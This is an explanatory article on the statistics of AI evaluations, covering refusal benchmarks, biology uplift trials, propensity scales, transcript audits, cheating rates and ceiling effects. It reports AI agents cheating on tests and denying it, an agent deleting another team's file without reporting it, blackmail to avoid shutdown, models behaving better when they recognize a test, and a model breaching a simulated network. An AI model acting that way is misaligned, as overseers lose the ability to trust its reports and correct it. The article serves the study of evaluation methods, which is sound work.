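Suppose developers A and B each enter 20 models in the broken-search test. An evaluator sorts the 40 models into a lower and an upper half by their estimated candour, then looks at one scenario:

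| Estimated level | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Upper half | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the comparisons within each half into one odds ratio, where N is the number of models in that half:

odds ratio = Σ(B passes × A fails / N) / Σ(B fails × A passes / N)

Here the odds ratio is (2 + 2) / (0.5 + 0.5), or 4. At the same level of candour, B's models have four times the odds of passing this scenario. Perhaps B trained its models on similar error messages. The ratio doesn't show why, so somebody has to read the scenario and the answers.

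Two groups of models can differ in average score without any item showing DIF. In the HarmBench data, models available only through their developers passed 78% of items and openly downloadable ones passed 51%, but Stewart and colleagues flagged no items in that comparison after matching the models by level.

They also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them within three bands of estimated level. To decide what counted as a large odds ratio, they simulated 5,000 datasets without any DIF and set the cut-off so that only 5% of them produced any flags. They flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they instead matched models on separate levels for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one flag remained. With a second method, which used each model's exact level instead of bands, the same change reduced the number of flags from 17 to two.

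A misleading total could produce this pattern. For example, two developers' models might have equal totals even though one developer's are stricter about copyright and the other's are stricter about everything else. Many copyright items would then seem to favour the first developer when models are matched on their total scores, but not when they are matched on their copyright scores alone.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. The narrower levels come from the same items the researchers were testing, so matching on them can hide a real difference between developers. The strict cut-off also leaves out many items that a looser one would flag. With a cut-off that allows a 5% false alarm rate on each item, the flags fell only from 94 to 50, and chance alone would produce about 20. If the badly fitted 2PL supplied the overall levels, some of the original 13 flags may come from poor matching.

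The scoring is another weakness. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B graded every answer on a five-point rubric, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks. An answer that one grader marked down by one point therefore counts the same as full compliance with a harmful request. If either grader marks down the way one developer's models phrase their refusals, the item will seem to favour the other developer. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model, so self-preference could also affect the comparison. Experts could check the scoring by labelling the 32 models' answers to the 13 flagged items, only 416 in total.

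### Agreement with other tests

HarmBench has some convergent validity despite its mixed content. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that score high on it also tend to score high on another refusal test and to refuse harmless requests more often. The score may be a reasonable index of how strict a model is overall, though a developer can't tell from it which kinds of request the model refuses.

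Capability tests are more likely to fail on discriminant validity. METR (2026) notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. A virology score that rises with every new model may therefore reflect little more than general ability. An evaluator can test for this by predicting virology scores from mathematics and programming scores, then checking whether the unexplained part of the virology scores predicts anything about virology.

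A test that mostly measures general ability may be good enough for some decisions, as long as general ability and virology skill rise together. They would stop rising together if a developer removed virology from a model's training data. The model could then still score as dangerous after the danger had fallen, which would hide that the removal had worked.

### Refusals in capability scores

Refusals distort capability scores, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. In April 2026 SecureBio ran several biology tests on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and left refused questions out of the scores to correct for this. On a test about human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Two older models had higher corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%.

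Leaving out refusals assumes that a model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. It might not, because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and scores s on the others, its score without refusals must lie between two limits:

lowest = s(1 − r)

highest = s(1 − r) + r

A model that refuses 35% of the items and scores 70% on the rest could have scored anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5% if it had answered them all. If it refuses 90%, the range is 7% to 97%, which is too wide to be of much use. Many evaluators count refusals as 0, which gives the lowest possible score.

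SecureBio also found the opposite problem in one protein design task. GPT-5.5 announced a refusal in every run but still earned marks, because it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. The corrected score discards all of these runs, along with the evidence that the model was helping. Evaluators should separately record whether the model said it was refusing and how much usable help it gave.

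The best solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Turning off external filters isn't enough. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without biological content filters, and the model still refused so many of the tasks in one set that few results were left to interpret.

### From test answers to laboratory work

A dangerous-capability score is supposed to indicate what people could do with the model's help. Two February 2026 studies tested this with biology novices and mid-2025 models, and their results were very different.

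In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten answered the question sets, alternating between having language models and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long coding task each under one of the two conditions. Novices did better with models on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

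Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio. The accuracies they report rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is large by either measure, but only ten people answered the question sets, so it's unclear how well the figure would hold for other novices.

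Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus, and staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

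With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. But if models had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.16, as Zhang and colleagues found for test questions, about 23% of the people who had models would have finished. That is 3.4 times the rate in the other group, which is outside the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect that large on completion.

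The models may still have helped. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. A pooled analysis, which they planned after seeing the low completion rates, estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That conclusion is less secure after a later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which examined a step where participants had to choose the right materials, a task they could do entirely on a computer. The original coding counted 56 participants with access to models as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several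 options that happened to include the right ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of the 12 in 56, or 21%, that the original coding implied. Many participants failed at a stage much like a written test, partly because the models gave them wrong advice. (The mistake in the coding also shows that the outcome used to validate a test may need validating itself.)

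Models that did well on written biology tests could still fail to help these novices because, as Hong and colleagues point out, experts write the test questions in precise technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models don't make. The trial is therefore probably a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

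The contrast between the studies shows that an evaluator can't assume a gain on test questions will carry over to the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the tests have no predictive value. The studies differed in participants, tasks and time limits as well as outcomes. Both also let people choose among several models, so neither can show whether a model with a higher test score helps people more. Finding that out would require randomly assigning novices to models with different scores.

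METR suggests running trials about twice a year to validate the cheaper tests that developers can run on every model. It says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward, but doing so would divide the participants into smaller groups. Only four participants with access to models finished the core tasks, so a trial of this kind would have to use partial progress as its main outcome.

Even a perfect trial would not show how far laboratory success translates into harm, which at present can only be estimated by judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

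### Equal index scores and unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and people grade the results by hand. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first on the index. But Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded work, 17 points lower than Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

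A month earlier, the index had matched task results more closely. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on tasks of this kind, and their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166. Their strengths still differed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but only 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Models with similar totals can have different skills, and a particular job may need some of those skills much more than others.

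These comparisons can't show how well the index predicts real work in general, because pairing models with the same index score removes all the variation that the index could have explained. Across models from several years, it might predict very well. But an evaluator who sets a cut score on an index has to treat models with equal scores alike, and so first needs to know how much those models differ in practice. A difference of 17 points is large if the decision depends on what the models can do.

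## Measuring propensities

A higher score on a capability index always means more capability, but the best level of a propensity is often somewhere in the middle. An agent that asks permission before every step is useless, while one that never asks will eventually delete something it shouldn't. Behaviour also depends on the situation. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that people's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicts their behaviour in another. Similarly, a model that tells a student its search failed may not tell a manager with a deadline. The worst behaviour may also be so rare that a model passes hundreds of tests before anyone sees it.

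### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a model goes through n independent runs of the broken-search test and never invents a result. If its true rate of inventing results is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs the limit is 0.99%. Lower limits require many more runs:

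| 95% upper limit | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A 1% upper limit on the failure rate isn't very reassuring for a popular model, since a million similar conversations could contain 10,000 failures. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 300 runs would show no failures 74% of the time.

The limit also applies only to the situations that the evaluator sampled. Imagine a model that always invents results in 5% of situations, perhaps whenever the user mentions a deadline, and never does so in the others. An evaluator can spend 300 runs on it in several ways:

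| Design | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 300 runs | 95% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 runs each | 21% |
| 300 scenarios, 1 run each | Less than one in a million |

With a single scenario, the evaluator would probably report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate of a model that fails in 5% of situations. Real models show a less extreme version of this pattern. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scores were similar across runs for scenarios that produced the behaviour strongly or hardly at all, but varied a lot for those in the middle. Repeating a scenario that never provokes the behaviour therefore adds little information.

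Even 300 different scenarios won't help if they all leave out the same thing, which can happen when one person or one model writes them all. Searching for scenarios that provoke a rare behaviour is a good way to find out whether it exists. But the resulting rate depends on how hard the evaluator searched, so it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Too little and too much

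In the 2PL, the usual item response model, the chance of success always rises with the model's level. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replaced this curve with a hill, so that a model succeeds only if its propensity is inside an interval:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's propensity, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the item's interval. The first σ becomes small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. If b_u is infinite, too much is never a problem and the formula reduces to the 2PL.

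The other two terms adjust the shape of the hill. With r as half the width of the interval,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

a′ sets how steep the sides are, starting from a basic steepness a and increasing as the interval narrows. A raises the top of the hill to exactly 1.

One of the paper's examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth $15 on average, more than either of the others. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give this item an interval from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1, the formula gives these chances of choosing correctly:

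| Risk aversion (θ) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

Another example explains why the top of the hill has to be 1. A model must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight fondness for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can like red a good deal more and still choose correctly. The second item has a wider interval, but a model that prefers blue should get both right every time. Without A, the formula would wrongly give it a lower chance on the narrower item. (The adjustment has a gap of its own, because 1/r is undefined when the two limits are equal.)

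Because there were too few unrelated models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each item and assign its interval using a written rubric. This leaves only θ to estimate, as the value that makes one model's successes and failures most probable. However, any error in the intervals carries over into the estimate of θ.

Twelve models answered about 250 easy multiple-choice items written for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). They answered under system prompts that asked for seven levels of the propensity, from −3 to +3, and also without these prompts. The requested and measured levels correlated at 0.90 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For extraversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.90, and one was as low as 0.12. Some models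 had strong tendencies even without these prompts, such as Llama 3.2, which scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

These correlations show that the scale responds when a model is told to act differently, which is a necessary but easy check. The estimates can also be unreliable. On a scale meant to run from −3 to 3, the estimate for OpenAI's o1 at the lowest requested level of ultracrepidarianism was −13.68, with an uncertainty of 393.

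The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer each of 360 reading questions correctly. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. Using only the questions' demands on 18 capabilities, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.673 for models with a neutral prompt. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) Adding each question's rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average to 0.689. On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, adding propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier had not been trained on the benchmark, and by a negligible 0.0015 when it had.

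The gains are small, and the classifier's inputs described the questions, not the model's own θ. The gains are therefore evidence that propensity ratings contain useful information about a question. A stronger test for safety purposes would estimate θ for several models on one set of tasks and check whether it predicts which models misbehave more on another set.

### A battery of 28 propensities

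*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, agreeableness, Machiavellianism and conformity. Experts in AI and psychology derived the definitions from research on people and wrote a seven-level rubric for each propensity. On the cooperativeness rubric, for example, a model with a mild bias towards independence gives up small gains to avoid working with others, while a model with a strong bias cooperates only in an emergency.

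GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 items set in high-stakes contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item has one option that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason. GPT-4o also recorded its target interval for each item. GPT-5.1 then used the rubric to assign its own interval to each item, without access to the target interval.

The two intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of items, and both limits were within one level on 83.2%. The generator used only six intervals, in equal numbers, so even a rater that always answered "−2 to +2" would have been within one level on two thirds of the items. The average overlap between intervals was 0.80, but always answering "−3 to +3" would have produced 0.71. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

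Each of the six intervals extends to one end of the scale, so no item penalizes both too little and too much of the propensity. An evaluator can still place a model between the extremes by combining items that penalize too little with items that penalize too much, but the battery doesn't yet test the hill-shaped curve that makes the method new.

Romero and colleagues say they checked only internal consistency. They did not estimate any AI system's propensities, and the intervals have no ground truth because the same rubrics guided both the writing and the rating of the items. They also say that further testing is needed to show whether the battery's closely related pairs, such as need for power and valuing power, are separate constructs. By the standards of clinical scales, the battery is a well-documented item pool that has not yet been piloted. The next steps would be to give it to a range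 of models, repeat it, compare it with other measures of the same traits, and test whether it predicts anything.

A further problem for safety is that an answer counts as correct if it serves the goal stated in the item. The interval therefore shows when a tendency interferes with that goal, rather than when it harms someone. If the goal were to close a sale, a manipulative answer could be correct.

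### Audits of long transcripts

Multiple-choice items can't show how a model behaves over a long piece of work. Behavioural audits use one model to create the situation and another to grade what happens. Anthropic built Petri to explore a model's behaviour broadly and launched it in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, an auditor model plays the users and tools over many turns, and a grader scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy. People then read the most worrying transcripts. The pilot covered 14 models and 111 instructions, and the version described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with over 170 instructions. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

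As with any grader's flags, people also need to read a random sample of the other transcripts.

Bloom, which Anthropic researchers released two months after Petri, measures one behaviour at a time. It generates scenarios from a description of the behaviour, plays them out and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues published results for 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and going along with a user's delusions.

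To check the grader, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand after they had finished adjusting its prompt. The rank correlation with the human labels was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are good, but with 40 transcripts the 95% confidence interval for the higher one is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts for each, so the overall correlation can't show whether the grader is good at scoring any particular behaviour. A rank correlation also ignores how severely the grader scores, but they checked for this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and found the best agreement at the two ends.

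The researchers also tested whether Bloom can detect behaviour they had deliberately induced. They used system prompts to give models ten odd habits, then compared these models with the same models without the prompts. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Bloom was therefore probably right not to separate them, and the researchers were wrong to assume that they would differ.

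The choice of auditor can affect results as much as the choice of grader. For one habit, growing increasingly peppy during a conversation, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points with most auditors but by only one point when GPT-5 played the user. Evaluators who compare two releases therefore need to use the same auditor and grader for both.

### A cheating rate over 25 scenarios

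Cheating is easier to verify than most propensities because it often leaves traces. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used hidden tests, a check for edited test files and a model grader to detect cheating in programming tasks, then compared all three methods with human review. The grader did very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It describes these as percentages of scenarios, which can't be right, since 62.8% of 25 is 15.7, not a whole number.

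A difference that large is certainly real, but smaller ones may not be. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches the 8.0% rate of Gemini 4 Neon, the best of Google's models.

Very different models can also have the same average over 25 scenarios. One model might cheat in 4% of runs in every scenario, while another always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. Both average 4%. If the second model cheats when cleaning up shared storage, and a company uses it for that a fifth of the time, it will cheat in 20% of its work there. The published average gives every scenario equal weight, but the scenarios probably aren't equally common in anyone's actual work.

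The construct is also broad, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. That is bad behaviour, but it may have more to do with carelessness than with gaming a score.

Two studies show how much measured rates of cheating depend on test conditions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cyber tasks with three different prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, although four models cheated more. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with rates near zero on standard tasks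 cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because they could no longer solve them honestly. A low rate on tasks that a model finds easy may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when it is stuck.

Gray Swan keeps its items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how typical the scenarios are. The best check would be to compare them with behaviour in real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a model classified 6.0% of them as reward hacking. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one, so they can't yet be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Evaluators could still use them to find kinds of misbehaviour that their scenarios leave out.

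### Models that recognize the test

People tend to describe themselves too favorably on personality questionnaires, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists this, along with coaching and test familiarity, among the threats that carry over from human testing to AI evaluation. For example, a model can learn to say "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong.

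A model that recognizes a test and behaves well because of it does something similar. If it recognizes a share q of the scenarios,

observed rate = q × rate when it recognizes the test + (1 − q) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose a model recognizes a share q of scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in those. If its observed rate of misbehaviour is 1%, its rate in the other scenarios is 1%/(1 − q). With q at 43%, the share of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts that Anthropic's grader flagged for recognition, that rate is about 1.8%, which isn't much worse than 1%. With q at 95%, it is 20%. As q approaches 1, the observed rate becomes almost useless as an estimate of the rate in unrecognized scenarios. Graders tend to underestimate q because they can detect recognition only when the model gives some sign of it.

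The calculation also assumes that the model would have misbehaved equally often in both groups of scenarios. The most tempting scenarios may be the most contrived and so the easiest to recognize, which would make the true rate even higher.

Psychologists detect flattering self-descriptions by including statements that are almost never true, such as "I have never told a lie", and distrusting people who agree with many of them. Evaluators can check more directly by running the same scenario twice from the same starting point, once with the clues that it is a test and once without them. If the model behaves worse without the clues, the original test overstated how well it behaves. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

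### Questionnaires for models

Researchers have also given models personality questionnaires written for people. The results have some predictive value when the researchers induce the personality themselves. Romero and colleagues cite work in which personality types induced by prompts carried over into other tasks, and work that linked induced narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy to behaviour relevant to safety. In both cases, the prompt could have changed the questionnaire answers and the behaviour separately, so this is weak evidence that an ordinary model's answers predict what it will do. Romero and colleagues also warn that the personalities of models from before extended reasoning may be unstable across questionnaires and languages.

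A questionnaire depends on the model's reports about itself, and these can be wrong even about something it has just done. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a study of cheating on its cyber tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If a model won't reliably report breaking a rule a few minutes ago, its agreement with "I follow the rules" is poor evidence about its future conduct. Questionnaires may still be useful for tracking how a model presents itself to users, which is a different construct.

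### The argument about motives

Reports on propensities often explain behaviour as well as count it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) recalls earlier experiments in which models would blackmail a user "to avoid being shut down". That phrase attributes a goal to the model, which is a much stronger claim than saying the model wrote a threatening message after reading about its replacement.

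*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) objects to claims made in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers had reported that chimpanzees could form sentences in sign language, but film of one of them, Nim, later showed that he was often copying signs his trainers had just made. The paper argues that both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Similarly, an evaluator who writes a scenario full of hints about blackmail may be prompting the behaviour they then report as the model's own plan.

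One reply is that a developer can measure dangerous behaviour without settling what causes it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose measuring stable patterns in behaviour while leaving open whether there is a mind behind them. UK AISI's study comes close to this. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, which a reader can check without knowing the model's intentions. It used a model monitor to count these runs and compared the monitor's results with cases that people had found by hand. According to a Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. The institute added that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive. Because these rates have a stated definition, the complaint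 about anecdotes has less force here than it had in 2025.

A single well-documented case study can prove that a model is able to sabotage code under some conditions, even though it can't show how often that happens or why.

Other researchers would reply that motives matter because they help predict behaviour in new situations. A model that cheats because it misread the rules should stop when the rules are clearer, while one pursuing a high score may look for another loophole. Kouremetis found both patterns. Stricter prompts reduced cheating overall, but the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that in 72% of cheating episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often one that treated the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Such reasoning is evidence about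 motive, but as a kind of self-report it may leave out what drove the behaviour.

Summerfield and colleagues are right that a transcript alone rarely justifies a phrase like "to avoid being shut down", but experiments can test it. An evaluator can run the original scenario, a version without the threat of shutdown, and a version where the threat remains but blackmail can't prevent it. If the model blackmails the user equally often in all three, the phrase is wrong. If it does so only when blackmail could prevent the shutdown, the phrase is a reasonable summary of when the behaviour occurs, whatever is going on inside the model.

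## Ceiling effects and decision thresholds

Propensities can be hard to measure because the worst behaviour is rare. Capability tests increasingly have the opposite problem because models pass nearly everything. When most scores are near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish between models. Psychometricians call this a ceiling effect, and AI researchers usually call it saturation. It matters most when a developer has set a threshold on the scale and has to decide whether a new model is above or below it.

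### How a test loses precision at the top

A test of 40 pass/fail items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, measures a model at level 0 more precisely than a model at level 3. At level 0, the total item information is 40 × 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5, so the standard error of the model's estimated level is 1/√22.5, or 0.21. A model at level 3 passes 98.9% of the items, which reduces the total information to 0.98 and raises the standard error to about 1.0.

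| Model's level | Expected score out of 40 | Standard error of the level | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.21 | Almost zero |
| 1 | 32.7 | 0.27 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 38.1 | 0.50 | 14% |
| 3 | 39.6 | 1.01 | 64% |
| 4 | 39.9 | 2.12 | 91% |

Improving from level 0 to level 1 adds nearly 13 passes, while improving from level 3 to level 4 adds about a third of a pass. A perfect score makes it unlikely that a model is below level 1.7 but sets no upper limit on its level. An evaluator would need about 920 of these items to measure a model at level 3 as precisely as 40 items measure a model at level 0.

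Percentage scores hide the ceiling effect because their error bars are smallest where the scores are least informative. The standard error of the raw score is 3.2 items at level 0 but only 0.7 items at level 3.

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. A model at level −3 passes almost no items, so its level is as uncertain as that of a model at level 3.

### Easy items, coarse rubrics and broken keys

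Scores can flatten out for three reasons, and each needs a different repair.

The items may be too easy for current models. Stewart and colleagues left three refusal datasets in HELM Safety out of their analysis. The mean pass rate on these datasets was between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. They note that saturation depends on which models are tested, so the easy datasets might still separate weaker models.

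Saturated datasets also hide differences between models when evaluators average them with better ones. Suppose two models both score 0.93 on the three easy datasets, but one scores 0.40 on HarmBench and the other 0.90. Their averages over all four datasets are 0.80 and 0.92, so averaging shrinks the gap from 50 percentage points to 12.5.

The rubric may also have no grade for better work. In the broken-search test, a model that admits the search failed gets the same top grade as one that also explains which parts of the question it can answer from memory and suggests where to look for the rest. Adding a higher grade would separate these two models, but adding harder scenarios wouldn't. Anthropic did something similar with a task in which models predict and design biological sequences. It had been scoring each model's best design, and found that the median score across all of a model's designs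 separated recent models better.

Finally, faulty items can cap the score. If four of the 40 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly gets 36. Its successors also get 36, and the evaluator may conclude that progress has stalled 10% short of a perfect score. The quickest way to find faulty items is to read the strongest models' failures. If several strong models give the same "wrong" answer to an item, an expert should check the key before the evaluator classifies the item as hard.

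### Saturation in biology tests

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological evaluations for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models mostly scored below human experts on such sets in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they clearly outscored the experts on most of them. Two of the three most popular sets were largely saturated by then. The exception was the third, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialties.

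The VCT still isn't saturated. In July 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.59 for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221, and every recent model scores far above that, so the threshold no longer helps distinguish between them.

Anthropic's two long virology tasks, in which a model has to plan a complicated process from start to finish, have a threshold of 0.80. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, and in September Anthropic reported 0.81 and 0.87 for Claude Mythos 5.1. These results hardly affected the safeguards, because Anthropic was already treating its recent models as having reached the lower of its two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one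 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic still had to decide about the higher threshold, and it considers its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for that decision.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Most tests of dangerous capabilities measure something a person would need to cause harm, such as the ability to troubleshoot an experiment. A model that lacks a necessary skill can't supply it, so a low score on a sound test is good evidence of safety. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the person would also need other things. Ho and Berg make the same point about biology benchmarks.

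Some invented numbers show how large the asymmetry can be. Suppose one new model in five could really help a novice do serious harm, and 98% of those models pass a written test. The value of the test then depends on how many harmless models pass it as well:

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8% | 38% |
| 95% | 9% | 21% |

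When 40% of harmless models pass, a fail lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to under 1%, while a pass raises it only to 38%. Once nearly all harmless models pass, a pass barely changes the probability. A fail also becomes less reassuring, because dangerous models make up a larger share of the few that fail.

A low score can rule out a capability only if a model with that capability would have scored high. Refusals, sandbagging and poor prompting can all lower a score, and faulty items can cap it. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. A grader compares its diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that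 the model can't replace them. That is sensible if the recorded causes are right. But if the engineers had misdiagnosed a fifth of the problems, a model that diagnosed every problem correctly would score about 80%, and Anthropic would wrongly conclude that it couldn't replace the staff.

The asymmetry is weaker when the test is close to the harmful act. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. This is direct evidence that the models can break into a network of this kind without human help, but it doesn't show that they could do so at every company, because nobody was defending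 the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

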